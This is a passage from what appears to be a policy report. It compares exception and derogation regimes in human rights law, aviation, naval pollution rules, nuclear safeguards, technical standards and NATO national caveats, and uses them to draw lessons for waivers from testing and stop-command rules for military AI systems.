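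The biggest difference from the trade rules is who judges necessity. A WTO panel leaves that judgment to the state, whereas the European Court of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee can decide that a government suspended rights more than it had to. A government must also lift the measures once the danger has passed, though neither human rights treaty sets a deadline.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the British government derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions, partly because they applied only to foreigners when some British citizens posed a similar threat. The European court agreed in 2009. Both courts largely deferred to the government on whether the danger was real but examined its response much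 more closely.

### Which governments derogate?

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) collected 586 notices that 33 states had filed under these two treaties and the American Convention on Human Rights. To identify governments that could have derogated but did not, coders searched the US State Department's annual human rights reports for emergencies. Between 1977 and 2007, there were 1,193 cases in which a country that belonged to at least one of the treaties had an emergency in a given year. Governments derogated in only about 20 percent of them.

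In the fullest statistical model, stable democracies had about two and a half times the odds of derogating that other states had, and countries where a court could rule on the executive's actions had about twice the odds of countries without such a court. The combination mattered most, since stable democracies without such a court had only about a seventh of the odds of those with one. The study could not distinguish them statistically from unstable or undemocratic states that also lacked one.

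Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments derogate to gain time at home. By filing a notice, a government assures voters and judges that its restrictions are lawful and temporary. This makes them more willing to wait and gives them a standard to hold the government to later. A ruler who faces no such check can violate the treaty without filing one. The researchers found no sign that dependence on American or European aid and trade affected the decision. Their measure of courts is crude because it covers only whether a court had the power to review the executive, not whether it used that power. Still, the results suggest that governments file notices mainly when somebody at home can punish them for not doing so.

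Expiry dates proved a weak limit. Peru's constitution caps a state of emergency at 60 days but allows extensions, and Peru filed 264 notices, nearly half of the total. Israel's derogation has been in place since 1991. The 2024 American framework on national security AI had the same weakness, because its one-year waivers were renewable.

Listing rights as protected doesn't ensure that governments respect them, either. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, used notified emergencies to test whether treaties restrain governments. A government that took the covenant seriously would not increase its violations of rights that it may never suspend. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite earlier work by Neumayer that found autocracies increased their violations of most covenant rights during emergencies.

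During the pandemic, in the spring of 2020, ten members of the Council of Europe derogated from the European Convention: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom imposed strict lockdowns without derogating. *Pandemic Pass?* observes that the states which derogated do not fit the 2011 finding about democracies. The treaties already allow proportionate limits on movement and assembly to protect public health, so a government could plausibly argue that it did not need to derogate. But the Human Rights Committee complained in April 2020 that several states had taken emergency measures without notifying anyone. A missing notice can therefore mean that a government stayed within the ordinary rules or that it ignored them.

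### When a private firm does the work

A government may also claim that national security puts a matter outside the law. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this claim in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). France and Belgium had required telecoms companies to keep data on all their customers' communications. The governments argued that EU law did not apply, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

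The court held that EU law covers the duties a state places on private firms for its security, but not what the state does entirely by itself. Under the ruling, a government facing a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may still order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period, if a court or independent body can review the order.

Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the EU's AI Act disregards this distinction, because its military and security exclusion also covers private firms. Member states had already tried to put nearly identical wording into a privacy regulation in 2021, after losing in court. Vogiatzoglou writes that the exclusion arguably contradicts the court's case law, which ranks above an ordinary statute, and that a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

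Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the court was interpreting laws that already applied to telecoms companies. It did not say that every new EU statute must cover security work, and a legislature may normally decide how far its own statute extends. This is a fairly strong defence of the exclusion, but the exclusion does not free companies from other EU law, as Vogiatzoglou also stresses. If a security service uses an AI system on personal data that an internet provider collected, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights may still apply.

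### Reviewing a classified override

Suppose state A fields an AI targeting system without the independent test that the shared standard requires, and classifies its reasons. If the exception is self-judging, A's partners learn at most that A has invoked it. They may not learn even that, because Article XXI doesn't require notice. The WTO's agreement on services has a nearly identical exception but requires members to inform a council "to the fullest extent possible" when they use it and when they stop.

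Under the approach in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a panel could use public evidence to decide whether A faced an emergency and whether the system had any plausible connection to it. If A were at war, it would almost certainly win the case, since nearly any weapon plausibly helps a state defend itself. The panel would be more useful in peacetime, or if A used a distant conflict to excuse untested recruitment software. Drafters would also have to avoid copying all of Article XXI, because its clause on arms and military supplies does not require an emergency. An equivalent clause for military AI would cover a targeting system at all times.

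The derogation model would require more of A. A would have to announce that it had suspended the testing rule, name the kind of system and give its reasons, and it could not suspend the stop rule. A reviewer could then ask whether A really had no time to test. To find out, someone would have to see the operational plans, the test schedule and any results the developer already had, because public evidence would not be enough.

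| Question | Evidence | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an emergency? | UN resolutions, sanctions, public reports | A panel appointed by the partners |
| Is the system connected to it? | A general description of what the system does and where | The same panel |
| Was there no time for an independent test? | Operational plans and test schedules | A judge or inspector with A's security clearance |
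| Can operators still stop the system? | A demonstration and the system's logs | A cleared engineer from outside the programme |
| Is the override over? | A dated notice, backed by a test report | Any partner for the notice, and a cleared inspector for the report |

Britain already has a procedure for handling classified evidence. When the foreign detainees appealed, security-cleared lawyers known as special advocates saw the evidence and argued on the detainees' behalf, but could not freely discuss it with them. In 2009 the European court found this unfair to some detainees, who knew too little about the allegations to answer them. This objection matters less for a weapons test, because an engineer with security clearance can check a stop function without instructions from an accused person.

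Clearance creates a different problem, because A would choose who may judge it. National judges may also be reluctant to overrule their own defence ministry, as the D.C. Circuit was in the Anthropic case. A could reduce both problems by letting its partners nominate reviewers from a list of people it has already cleared. It could also seal the evidence on the day it grants the override, so later reviewers see what officials knew at the time rather than a justification they wrote afterwards.

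Even a good reviewer might be unable to make A withdraw the system. The Biden administration's proposal for trade disputes suggests a more realistic remedy, which is to compensate the other side without ruling on the security claim. For the targeting standard, the partners could keep the untested system out of joint operations until A had tested it, without anyone having to decide whether A's emergency was real.

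## How do aviation, shipping, nuclear and technical standards handle exceptions?

In most technical fields, officials and engineers handle safety exceptions through notices, reports and labels, and few exceptions reach a court or a panel. Aviation authorities, navies, nuclear inspectors and standards bodies have worked this way for decades, long enough to see where these methods fail.

### Filing a difference in aviation

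The 1944 Chicago Convention governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, keeps the detailed safety standards in annexes to the convention. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary. The state decides this alone, but it must immediately notify ICAO of how its practice differs from the standard.

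A training presentation by ICAO (2025) sets out the timetable for one amendment to the standards on aerodromes:

1. ICAO's Council adopted the amendment on 7 March 2022, and ICAO wrote to its member states on 30 March.
2. States had until 18 July to register disapproval. A majority could have stopped the amendment.
3. Each state had until 3 October to confirm that it would comply or to describe how it would differ.
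4. The amendment applied from 3 November.

The convention allows only sixty days after adoption for the third step, so in practice ICAO gives states much longer. States can file online and update their entries as national rules change. A state must also publish its significant differences in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the manual that foreign crews consult before flying there. For example, if a mountainous country has no room for the full safety strip beside a runway, it informs ICAO through its filing, but a crew about to land there needs to find that information in the manual.

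Under Article 33, if a state's requirements are less strict than ICAO's minimum, other states do not have to recognise its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates. They can therefore turn away a substandard aircraft, which the reciprocity of treaty reservations does not allow them to do.

States have been slow to report their differences from ICAO standards. An earlier ICAO text, which GlobalSpec excerpts, found that more than 70 percent of states had no effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, put the share of audited states with an effective system at over 60 percent, but 80 percent of states still had difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the manual. Pilots, who would use the manual, therefore get less reliable notice than ICAO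 does.

ICAO mostly blames a lack of qualified staff, the complexity of its own standards, and the difficulty of judging how far a national practice complies. Even a defence ministry that sincerely wanted to report its departures from an AI standard would face the same problems, and would have fewer experienced people to call on.

The number of states that file differences is a poor measure of success. By 2024, 188 of ICAO's 193 members had filed them electronically, but a state presumably counts even if its entries are old or incomplete. A state that files nothing is even harder to assess, because it may comply fully or may never have checked. ICAO (2018) reported fewer than 50 responses to its letters about amendments to Annex 9, which covers border formalities, so it did not know whether many states applied most of that annex. An AI standard could reduce this problem by treating a state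 as non-compliant until it confirms that it complies.

Notification between states also doesn't fix weak exemptions within them. ICAO found that 35 percent of states had problems with how they granted exemptions from their own aviation rules. These states often lacked criteria, reviewed the risk assessment poorly, or failed to attach conditions that would make up for the missing safeguard.

### Due regard over the Baltic

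Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft, including those in military, customs and police service, from nearly all of the treaty. In return, governments promise to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft. The treaty does not define "due regard", and nobody inspects air forces for compliance.

The exclusion matters most over international waters, where civil aircraft must follow ICAO's rules of the air and no state may file a difference from them. A military aircraft can fly in the same airspace without a flight plan, radio contact with controllers, or a working transponder, the device that transmits an aircraft's identity and position. Air traffic controllers and airliners' collision-avoidance systems both rely on transponders.

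Swedish authorities said that a Russian military aircraft caused a Scandinavian Airlines flight from Copenhagen to Poznan to change course in December 2014. The Moscow Times' *NATO Says Russian Military Jets Pose Risk to Civilian Planes in Baltic* (2014) reported that Sweden and Denmark summoned the Russian ambassadors and that Finland wanted ICAO to discuss "dark flights". Russia denied that a near collision had occurred and said that NATO aircraft fly with their transponders off in international airspace, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Another Near Collision in Baltics* (2014). A NATO spokesman said that NATO aircraft always kept their transponders on in European airspace.

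The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then examined the incidents and found that those between civil aircraft and "non-cooperative" military ones had increased significantly in 2014, particularly over the Baltic. It rated the risk to civil aviation as high (quoted in The Moscow Times' *Secretive Military Jets Pose Threat to Civil Planes*, 2015). The agency did not name Russia. It recommended that countries ensure their aircraft always maintain due regard over the sea (Fox News, 2015). This more or less repeated what the treaty had said since 1944.

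Russian military aircraft have continued to fly over the Baltic without transponder signals. In April 2024, German fighters based in Latvia took off to identify a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft, according to *Russia's “Catch Me If You Can” over the Baltic Sea*. On 24 April 2026, Polish F-16s intercepted two Russian Su-30 fighters that also had no flight plan, according to razomua.media's *Without a transponder over the Baltic*.

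The international rules on transponders and flight plans don't bind military aircraft, so commentators often overstate the legal case by calling these flights violations of international aviation rules. The duty of due regard does apply, but a crew can argue that it met that duty by tracking civil traffic on its own radar, or by flying in clear weather and keeping a lookout. Outsiders can't check either claim without the crew's data.

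The military need for secrecy is also doubtful in some cases. Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets scramble three times in a week* reports that the Russian aircraft NATO fighters scrambled to identify near Kaliningrad that week included cargo planes. Other Russian aircraft have used a transponder, filed a flight plan and kept radio contact on the same route. If a transport plane can follow these civil procedures on one flight to Kaliningrad, "due regard" arguably requires it to follow them on later flights there.

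In 2014, Carl Bildt, a former Swedish foreign minister, suggested an agreement that all military aircraft in international airspace over the Baltic would use transponders. Anyone with a receiver could check whether a crew had complied. A duty to keep a tamper-proof log of every stop command given to an AI system that selects targets would be similarly easy to check, whereas a duty to have due regard for safety would let each army decide whether it had complied.

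### What navies did under MARPOL

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, dates from 1973 and limits what ships may discharge, including oil and garbage. Article 3(3) excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. But it also requires each party to adopt measures so that these ships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable". The measures must not impair the ships' operations or operational capabilities.

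A navy therefore starts from the civilian rule and needs a reason to depart from it, and it judges that reason itself. The clause doesn't require the navy to report to anyone, and warships are immune from inspection in foreign ports.

Some naval engineers took the clause seriously from the beginning. In *IMCO 73 Anti-Pollution Regulations*, Lieutenant Carr told colleagues in the Royal Navy that warships would be exempt from the new regulations but "bound to comply" as far as was reasonable and practicable. Thirty years later, a British defence minister told Parliament that all the ministry's vessels complied with MARPOL or had systems as good or better. In the same answer, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 January 2003 vol 398 c328W* (2003), the minister added that every military ship had an environmental management system, that the ministry audited these systems regularly, and that crews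 reported any pollution incident. The ministry was describing its own conduct, but an opponent could have checked its claims against the audits.

The United States turned the clause into domestic law. The statute, *33 USC 1902* on OpenJurist, requires the heads of federal agencies to set standards for the ships that the treaty excludes, and the Department of Defense issued a regulation on how its warships must prevent oil pollution. Congress also went beyond the treaty by applying MARPOL's garbage rules to the navy. The navy struggled to follow those rules in "special areas" such as the Baltic and the Mediterranean, where ships may dump almost nothing. In 1996, Congress dropped a requirement for the navy to submit a compliance plan and added exceptions, according to the amendment history on CounselStack.

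The exceptions are narrow. A ship can use the exception for special areas only if it has unique military requirements in its design, construction, crew or operation, and full compliance would be technologically unfeasible or impair its operations. Even then, it must be at least 3 nautical miles from land to discharge a slurry of paper and food waste, and at least 12 to discharge shredded metal and glass. A waiver under the statute lasts at most a year, and each January the president must report the previous year's waivers to Congress with the reasons for them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no time limit on waivers, so it is less strict in this respect than the law on warships' garbage.

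The British and American records suggest that navies can follow most of a civilian standard without losing much. They are weak evidence about other fleets, because in both countries legislators asked questions and civilian shipbuilders had already developed much of the equipment. MARPOL doesn't require navies to report, so nobody can say how well a more secretive navy has done.

Even so, a duty like the one in MARPOL's second sentence would improve the AI texts. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence without attaching any such duty. With a similar clause, a defence ministry would have to apply the treaty's rules on transparency and oversight wherever they did not impair operations. It could probably keep a targeting system's capabilities secret, but it would struggle to justify exempting its recruitment software.

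### Nuclear material outside inspection

States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not ban other military uses, chiefly submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the model inspection agreement, a 1972 document known as INFCIRC/153, sets out how a state can withdraw material from inspection for such a use:

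1. The state tells the IAEA what the activity is. It confirms that nobody will use the material for nuclear explosives, and that the activity does not break any promise to use that material only for peaceful purposes.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances inspections will stop.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
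4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency may not approve or reject the military activity, or demand classified knowledge of it. The procedure protects secrets, as managed access does in chemical weapons inspections, but unlike managed access it leaves inspectors unable to monitor the material itself.

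An equivalent clause would be useful for AI. In the earlier example of a data centre with 3,000 unexplained chips, the operator could say that the chips were doing secret military work and give no further details. Under a rule like paragraph 14, its government would have to declare the number and type of exempt chips, agree on how long the exemption would last, and return the chips to inspection afterwards. Inspectors could then at least check that the totals added up. But an operator can switch a chip from permitted military work to training a prohibited model by loading different software, whereas turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes a chemical plant. An AI version would therefore also need some technical check on what the exempt chips were doing.

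### The dispute over naval reactors

For about fifty years, no state used paragraph 14. Then in September 2021 Australia announced a plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and the United Kingdom under the AUKUS partnership. Australia would be the first state without nuclear weapons to receive such submarines, and their reactors use weapons-grade uranium.

A paper critical of AUKUS, which the IAEA circulated to its members, estimates that the programme will use four tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so four tonnes would be enough for 160. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) describes paragraph 14 as a loophole that will put thousands of kilograms outside the inspection system. The reactor cores last as long as the submarines, so an exemption that looks temporary may last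 for decades. During that time, inspectors would lose their continuous record of where the material was, and other states could cite the exemption as a precedent.

The AUKUS partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote paragraph 14 for them. They also offer safeguards that the paragraph does not require. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, Australia will not enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or make fuel for the reactors, and the fuel will arrive in complete, welded power units. Turning that fuel into a weapon would require chemical processing in plants that Australia does not have and says it will not seek. The partners' agreement also forbids any transfer of material until Australia has a paragraph 14 arrangement with the IAEA.

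These are good answers to the fear that Australia itself will build a bomb, but they are less convincing about the precedent it sets. Rauf asks whether a later Australian government could reverse its promises, and another state could claim the same exemption without making similar ones. Australia's restraint would be a much better precedent if its arrangement made those promises conditions of the exemption, and if the IAEA published enough of the arrangement for others to copy.

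China has opposed the plan most persistently. At a workshop it organised in April 2025, it promoted discussion of the plan among governments at the IAEA (IAEA's *Chair's Summary* (2025)), while the partners insist that Australia may negotiate directly and confidentially with the IAEA's staff. China has an obvious interest in obstructing a rival's submarines, but its procedural argument has merit, because an exemption that affects every party's confidence in the inspections shouldn't be negotiated entirely in private. But the partners may be right that a political debate over each technical detail would slow the inspectors down.

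Brazil is developing its own submarine and will fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without more enrichment. But Brazil enriches uranium itself, which Australia has ruled out doing. An inspector would therefore worry mainly about the facilities in Brazil's case and the fuel in Australia's. Brazil's inspection agreement, which it shares with Argentina and their joint inspection agency, provides for "special procedures" for naval reactors, whereas Australia's refers to not applying safeguards. Rauf considers the two clauses essentially the same in scope.

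Neither set of talks appears to have finished. In September 2026 the partners still described Australia's arrangement as a future one. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) promised that it would go to the IAEA's Board of Governors "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board could reject it. Rauf wrote in February that Brazil's talks had reportedly made more initial progress, but that other members were still unclear about the procedures. At the Board's June meeting, the EU called for full consideration of any proliferation risks from AUKUS (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026)).

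South Korea has since begun seeking a similar arrangement. It agreed with the United States in October 2025 to pursue nuclear-powered submarines, and it formally notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It hopes to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s. In November, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, welcomed South Korea's commitment to its non-proliferation duties, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

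The timing fits the warnings about precedent, but Brazil's programme is much older than AUKUS, and South Korea has a nuclear-armed neighbour. AUKUS probably made the request easier to justify without being the reason for it. The one clear benefit of Paragraph 14 so far is that all three governments have had to approach the inspectors years before any submarine of their own goes to sea.

### How standards bodies label deviations

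Technical standards have the simplest system for marking an exception. National bodies can adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as their own. ISO/IEC Guide 21, *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), grades each national version by how closely it matches the original.

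| Grade | What it means | Does compliance with one version count as compliance with the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (IDT) | The same technical content, apart from small editorial changes | Yes, in both directions |
| Modified (MOD) | Technical changes that the national body has clearly identified and explained | Not in both directions |
| Not equivalent (NEQ) | Changes that nobody has clearly identified, or a version that keeps only a minority of the original | No, and it does not count as an adoption |

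Whether a national version of an international standard counts as "modified" or "not equivalent" depends largely on disclosure. A national body can change a good deal and still claim to have adopted the standard, as long as it lists and explains every technical change and keeps the structure easy to compare, but it loses that claim if it makes even a smaller change without identifying it. An identical version may carry the international standard's number as its own, but a modified one may use only a national number, with the international number and the letters MOD after its title.

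The guide accepts national security as a legitimate reason to deviate, along with health, the environment, climate and basic technological problems. It argues that "a clearly identified deviation will have a tendency to disappear", because people keep asking whether it is still necessary, while a hidden one may outlive its purpose. This is plausible, but the guide gives no supporting figures. The American power to refuse chemical weapons inspections is a counterexample, since it has been openly in statute since 1998.

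If two countries each make one seemingly minor change to the same standard, a product that meets one national version may fail the other, even though both countries say they have adopted the standard.

European bodies go further by restricting the reasons for deviating. Members of CENELEC, which writes Europe's electrical standards, normally have to adopt each standard unchanged. The main exception is an "A-deviation", which a country can get only if its law conflicts with the standard and its standards body has no power to change that law. The *A-deviations checklist for action* from CEN, CENELEC's sister organisation, requires the country to cite the law, attach a copy and name the clauses affected. If the technical committee accepts the request, it puts a warning in the standard's foreword and lists the deviation in an annex.

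KAN (2015), a German body for workplace safety standards, explains that that annex appears in every country's version of the standard but binds only the country concerned. A Spanish engineer can therefore see in the Spanish text that Denmark, for example, has a different rule. A separate category covers "special national conditions", which are features a country can't readily change, such as its climate or the design of its electricity grid.

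KAN adds that a conflict with subordinate technical regulations is not enough for an A-deviation. If a military AI standard had the same condition, a defence ministry could not justify a deviation by its own internal policy. It would first have to persuade a legislature to pass a law, which would be public.

EU law further limits the effect of these deviations. Where a standard falls under an EU directive, the European Commission's view is that compliance with an A-deviation is not mandatory. The deviation remains in the standard, but a country can keep out products that meet the common standard only by using the directive's safeguard procedure (*Adoption of European standards as Moldovan standards*, 2026).

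### What "modified" would tell the buyer of an AI system

If the testing and stop rules for targeting systems became an international standard, a supplier could offer a system certified to its own country's modified version. A foreign buyer would know from the label that the national text differs from the international one, that a list of the differences exists, and that the certificate does not prove compliance with the original. The label would not show whether the national version is safer or more dangerous, because Guide 21 uses the same label for both.

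| What the national version does | Example | Would a certified system also meet the international standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Contains less | It drops independent testing for systems that protect bases | Not necessarily |
| Contains more | It adds a new test every year | Yes, if the additions only make the rules stricter |
| Alters a part | It replaces the live stop command with a timer | Only if the standard accepts a timer as a stop |
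| Adds an alternative | It accepts testing by the developer as an equal option | Only if this supplier chose independent testing |

The buyer would therefore need to read the list. Aviation handles this better because ICAO asks states to classify each difference they file as more exacting, different in character or less protective. An AI label could use the same categories and print the result beside the letters, for example "MOD, less protective: independent testing". A procurement officer comparing forty products would learn more from those words than from a long annex.

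Someone would still have to check the classification. A government that replaced independent testing with its own test centre would probably call the change "different in character". Such misclassification would be harder if other adopters could challenge the category and have their disagreement printed next to it.

The label also describes only the text of a country's standard. A country could adopt the standard word for word, earn the "identical" grade, and then let its defence minister waive the testing rule for the system on sale. The buyer should ask for that system's test report and a list of any waivers it has received. If the seller refuses to supply them, the buyer should treat the system as untested.

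## What did national caveats do to allied operations?

A government that lends troops to a multinational command normally keeps final authority over what they do, through national caveats set beforehand and the right to refuse a particular task. Aviation authorities and standards bodies ask states to announce their exceptions in advance, but military commanders have sometimes learned of an ally's exception only when its troops refused an order. Critics have blamed caveats for serious failures in Kosovo and Afghanistan, though the evidence is often weaker than they suggest.

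### Caveats, red cards and calls home

Auerswald and Saideman, in *NATO at War* (2014), describe the usual restrictions. Some contingents must stay in their own sector or get permission to leave it. Some are allowed to fight only in defence, and some are barred from operating at night or in snow, or from working with particular partners. A government may also forbid commanders to split its battalion into smaller units, which makes the battalion much less useful against insurgents.

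Caveats cover situations a government foresaw. In other situations, an officer in each contingent, usually its most senior, holds what NATO calls the red card and can veto a task. In June 1999, Russian troops moved to take over Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO could. The alliance's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British troops to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson refused, telling Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark appealed to the head of the British armed forces without success.

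Governments normally list their official caveats for the multinational command. They are less open about unofficial ones, according to Saideman and Auerswald (2012), in *Comparing Caveats*, and some units also hold back on their own initiative because they expect political trouble at home. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations* (2005), adopted by legislators from the member states, commanders discover an undeclared caveat when they assign a mission to a unit and find that it isn't allowed to carry it out. A planner who knows that a battalion can't patrol at night can assign the night patrols to another one, but if the restriction is undeclared, nobody notices the gap until the patrol is due.

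### Kosovo, March 2004

In March 2004, crowds of ethnic Albanians attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo for two days. Nineteen people died, and rioters burned at least 29 churches and monasteries and more than 800 houses. The NATO-led peacekeeping force, KFOR, had about 18,500 troops in the province but failed to protect many of the victims.

Human Rights Watch concluded that caveats had severely hampered the response to the riots in Kosovo. Almost every contributing country had caveats, some of which limited the use of deadly force, kept troops in one sector, or required troops to get approval from their own capital before acting. Daniel Fried, an American diplomat, later said that caveats had let the riots spin out of control, and that no troops could step in for 48 hours while churches burned (Space War's *NATO Afghan Caveats Harmful*). Fried was pressing Germany to drop its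 caveats in Afghanistan at the time, so he had a reason to stress their role in Kosovo.

It is harder to blame caveats for what happened in particular places. Human Rights Watch's *Failure to Protect* recounts that French troops did not help the Serbs of Svinjare, although the troops' main base was a few hundred metres away and the crowd had walked past it. A limit on force or a wait for permission from Paris might explain this, but so might a bad decision by the officer in charge. A rule that kept troops in their own sector can't explain why they failed to act so close to their base.

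There were other causes too. Only about 6,000 of the troops had combat-related jobs, and the rest provided support. Amnesty International's *Kosovo/Kosova (Serbia and Montenegro)* criticised units that acted without apparent coordination and interpreted their mandates differently. The Economist's *Kosovo's March riots. The audit of war* called many of the French, German and Italian peacekeepers "woefully incompetent" and said that the Americans, Norwegians and Irish had excelled. Since nearly every contingent had caveats, simply having them can't explain that difference. To explain it, an outsider would have to compare the particular rules, which governments often classify.

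NATO responded at the time by rushing in about 2,000 more troops, according to Deutsche Welle. An internal UN report that The Economist saw recorded fears that the whole international mission would have collapsed if the riots had lasted another day or two. Caveats very probably slowed the response, but the evidence that they caused the failure at any one village is weak.

Governments then removed many of their caveats in Kosovo, and by late 2005 the Parliamentary Assembly considered the force far more flexible. But officers told Saideman and Auerswald that violence in the town of Mitrovica in 2008 may have revealed further caveats that nobody had declared.

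### Afghanistan

NATO took over the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in August 2003. There is no agreed count of the force's caveats. Dale (2006), in the Heritage Foundation paper *NATO in Afghanistan*, put the number at about 102 in December 2006 and judged that 50 of them had significantly hampered operations. Saideman and Auerswald give a range of 50 to 80 known restrictions, based on remarks by two generals at NATO's European military headquarters, James Jones in October 2006 and Karl-Heinz Lather in June 2008.

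The totals may differ because people count different things. Fermann and Frost-Nielsen, in *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018), note that scholars have no agreed definition of a caveat. They suggest comparing each country's limits on force with the coalition's rules of engagement, and recording limits on tasks and movement separately. Simple totals also give a ban on working in snow the same weight as a ban on leaving a quiet province.

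Germany's caveats drew the most criticism. Its troops had to stay largely in the relatively peaceful north unless the defence minister made an exception. German teams trained Afghan battalions and helped them call in artillery and air support, but stayed behind when those battalions went to fight elsewhere. Until 2009, German soldiers also could not attack first or fire at enemies who had begun to retreat or change position.

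The best-known incident took place in 2006 in the northern city of Meymana, where a crowd attacked a small Norwegian base. Auerswald and Saideman report that nearby forces, mostly German, could not help because their caveats kept them in their own areas. British troops eventually arrived from much further away. "It was a near thing," a senior American general told Auerswald and Saideman. The account is plausible but relies heavily on that one unnamed officer. German officials later said that NATO commanders had never asked their troops to come to an ally's aid and that the minister could have agreed to such a request. Officers from allied countries disagreed.

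Having to ask home governments for permission caused delays even when those governments had no objection. Several Canadian officers said that after a mass prison break in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan battalion reached an important operation about 24 hours late because the team needed permission from Paris. Canadian commanders had the same problem. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led NATO's effort in Kabul in early 2004, sometimes waited a day or more for an answer from Ottawa and had to look for other troops in the meantime.

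Commanders found ways around the restrictions. General Rick Hillier, the Canadian who led ISAF in 2004, had to ask a Canadian colonel for Canadian troops, so he often used more flexible contingents instead. Belgian colonel Roger Housen needed guards for a mission to collect heavy weapons in the dangerous Panjshir Valley. Belgium's caveats kept its troops at the Kabul airport and ISAF headquarters, its defence minister refused an exception, and no ally would provide guards. Housen took Belgian soldiers anyway. Officials in Brussels had no procedure for monitoring him, so they would have found out only if someone had died.

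Countries with looser caveats lost more soldiers. Combining Saideman and Auerswald's ratings of sixteen large contingents with the casualty figures in *NATO at War* gives this picture:

| Caveats | Contingents | Killed, 2001–2009 | Troops in late 2009 | Killed per 1,000 of those troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Denmark, Poland, UK, US | 1,238 | 43,630 | 28 |
| Medium, then loose | Canada, France | 174 | 5,900 | 29 |
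| Medium | Australia, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | 43 | 4,390 | 10 |
| Tight | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Romania, Spain, Turkey | 85 | 10,360 | 8 |

The last column divides nine years of deaths by the size of each force at one moment, so it is not a yearly death rate. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Spain, which had tight caveats but lost 22 soldiers per 1,000. The figures don't show how many deaths caveats shifted from one country to another, because a government willing to send troops to the violent south was probably also willing to let them fight there.

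American commanders made much larger claims. General John Craddock, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that caveats increased the risk to every service member in Afghanistan. Saideman and Auerswald write that caveats and troop shortages together gave the insurgents breathing room and forced the United States to nearly double its troops in 2009. They may be right, but their evidence doesn't separate the effect of the caveats from the effect of having too few soldiers. In their book, they also acknowledge the problems posed by the opium trade, Pakistan and Afghanistan's president.

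### Libya, 2011

Caveats seem to have done the least harm in NATO's air campaign in Libya. The Dutch government sent F-16s to patrol the no-fly zone but did not let them bomb ground targets, as Danish and Norwegian aircraft did. The Dutch had been less reluctant before. According to the subtitle of Janssen (2015), in *Small States and Military Operations*, the Netherlands "did Bomb in Kosovo, but not in Libya".

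Planners worked around the Dutch caveat by giving the strikes to other air forces. NATO had divided tasks similarly over Kosovo in 1999. Mello (2019), in *National restrictions in multinational military operations*, recounts that German aircraft carried missiles to suppress Serbian air defences and Norway ruled out ground attacks for its fighters. Caveats are easier to work around in the air than on the ground. A commander can assign each flight in advance, and another country's aircraft can cover the same target, but replacing the only battalion near a riot is much harder.

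Pilots in Libya also had something like a red card, and British crews called off bombing missions when they found civilians in the area. The Dutch restriction left more of the bombing to other countries, but it is hard to identify a mission that failed because of it.

### Why do some governments impose more caveats?

Saideman and Auerswald base their explanation on about 85 interviews with senior officers and officials. In a coalition government, several parties must agree before troops can go. The least enthusiastic party asks for conditions, the others accept them to save the mission, and the conditions become caveats. Caveats are hard to remove later because all the parties must agree again. A president, or a prime minister whose party has a majority, has less need to bargain, so caveats depend on whether that leader cares more about the mission's result or about how the troops behave.

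They compare the sixteen countries in the table. Seven of the eight they class as coalitions had medium or tight caveats, with Denmark as the exception. But two of their placements are odd. They count Turkey as a coalition, although one party had governed it alone since 2002, and they put Australia in the other group, although it had a coalition until 2007. If the two countries swap places, each group has three members with tight caveats, but Denmark is the only coalition government with loose ones, compared with five of the other eight countries by 2009. Coalition governments therefore seem unlikely to have loose caveats, but tight caveats are not unusual under a single strong leader.

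The three countries they studied closely fit the theory in different ways:

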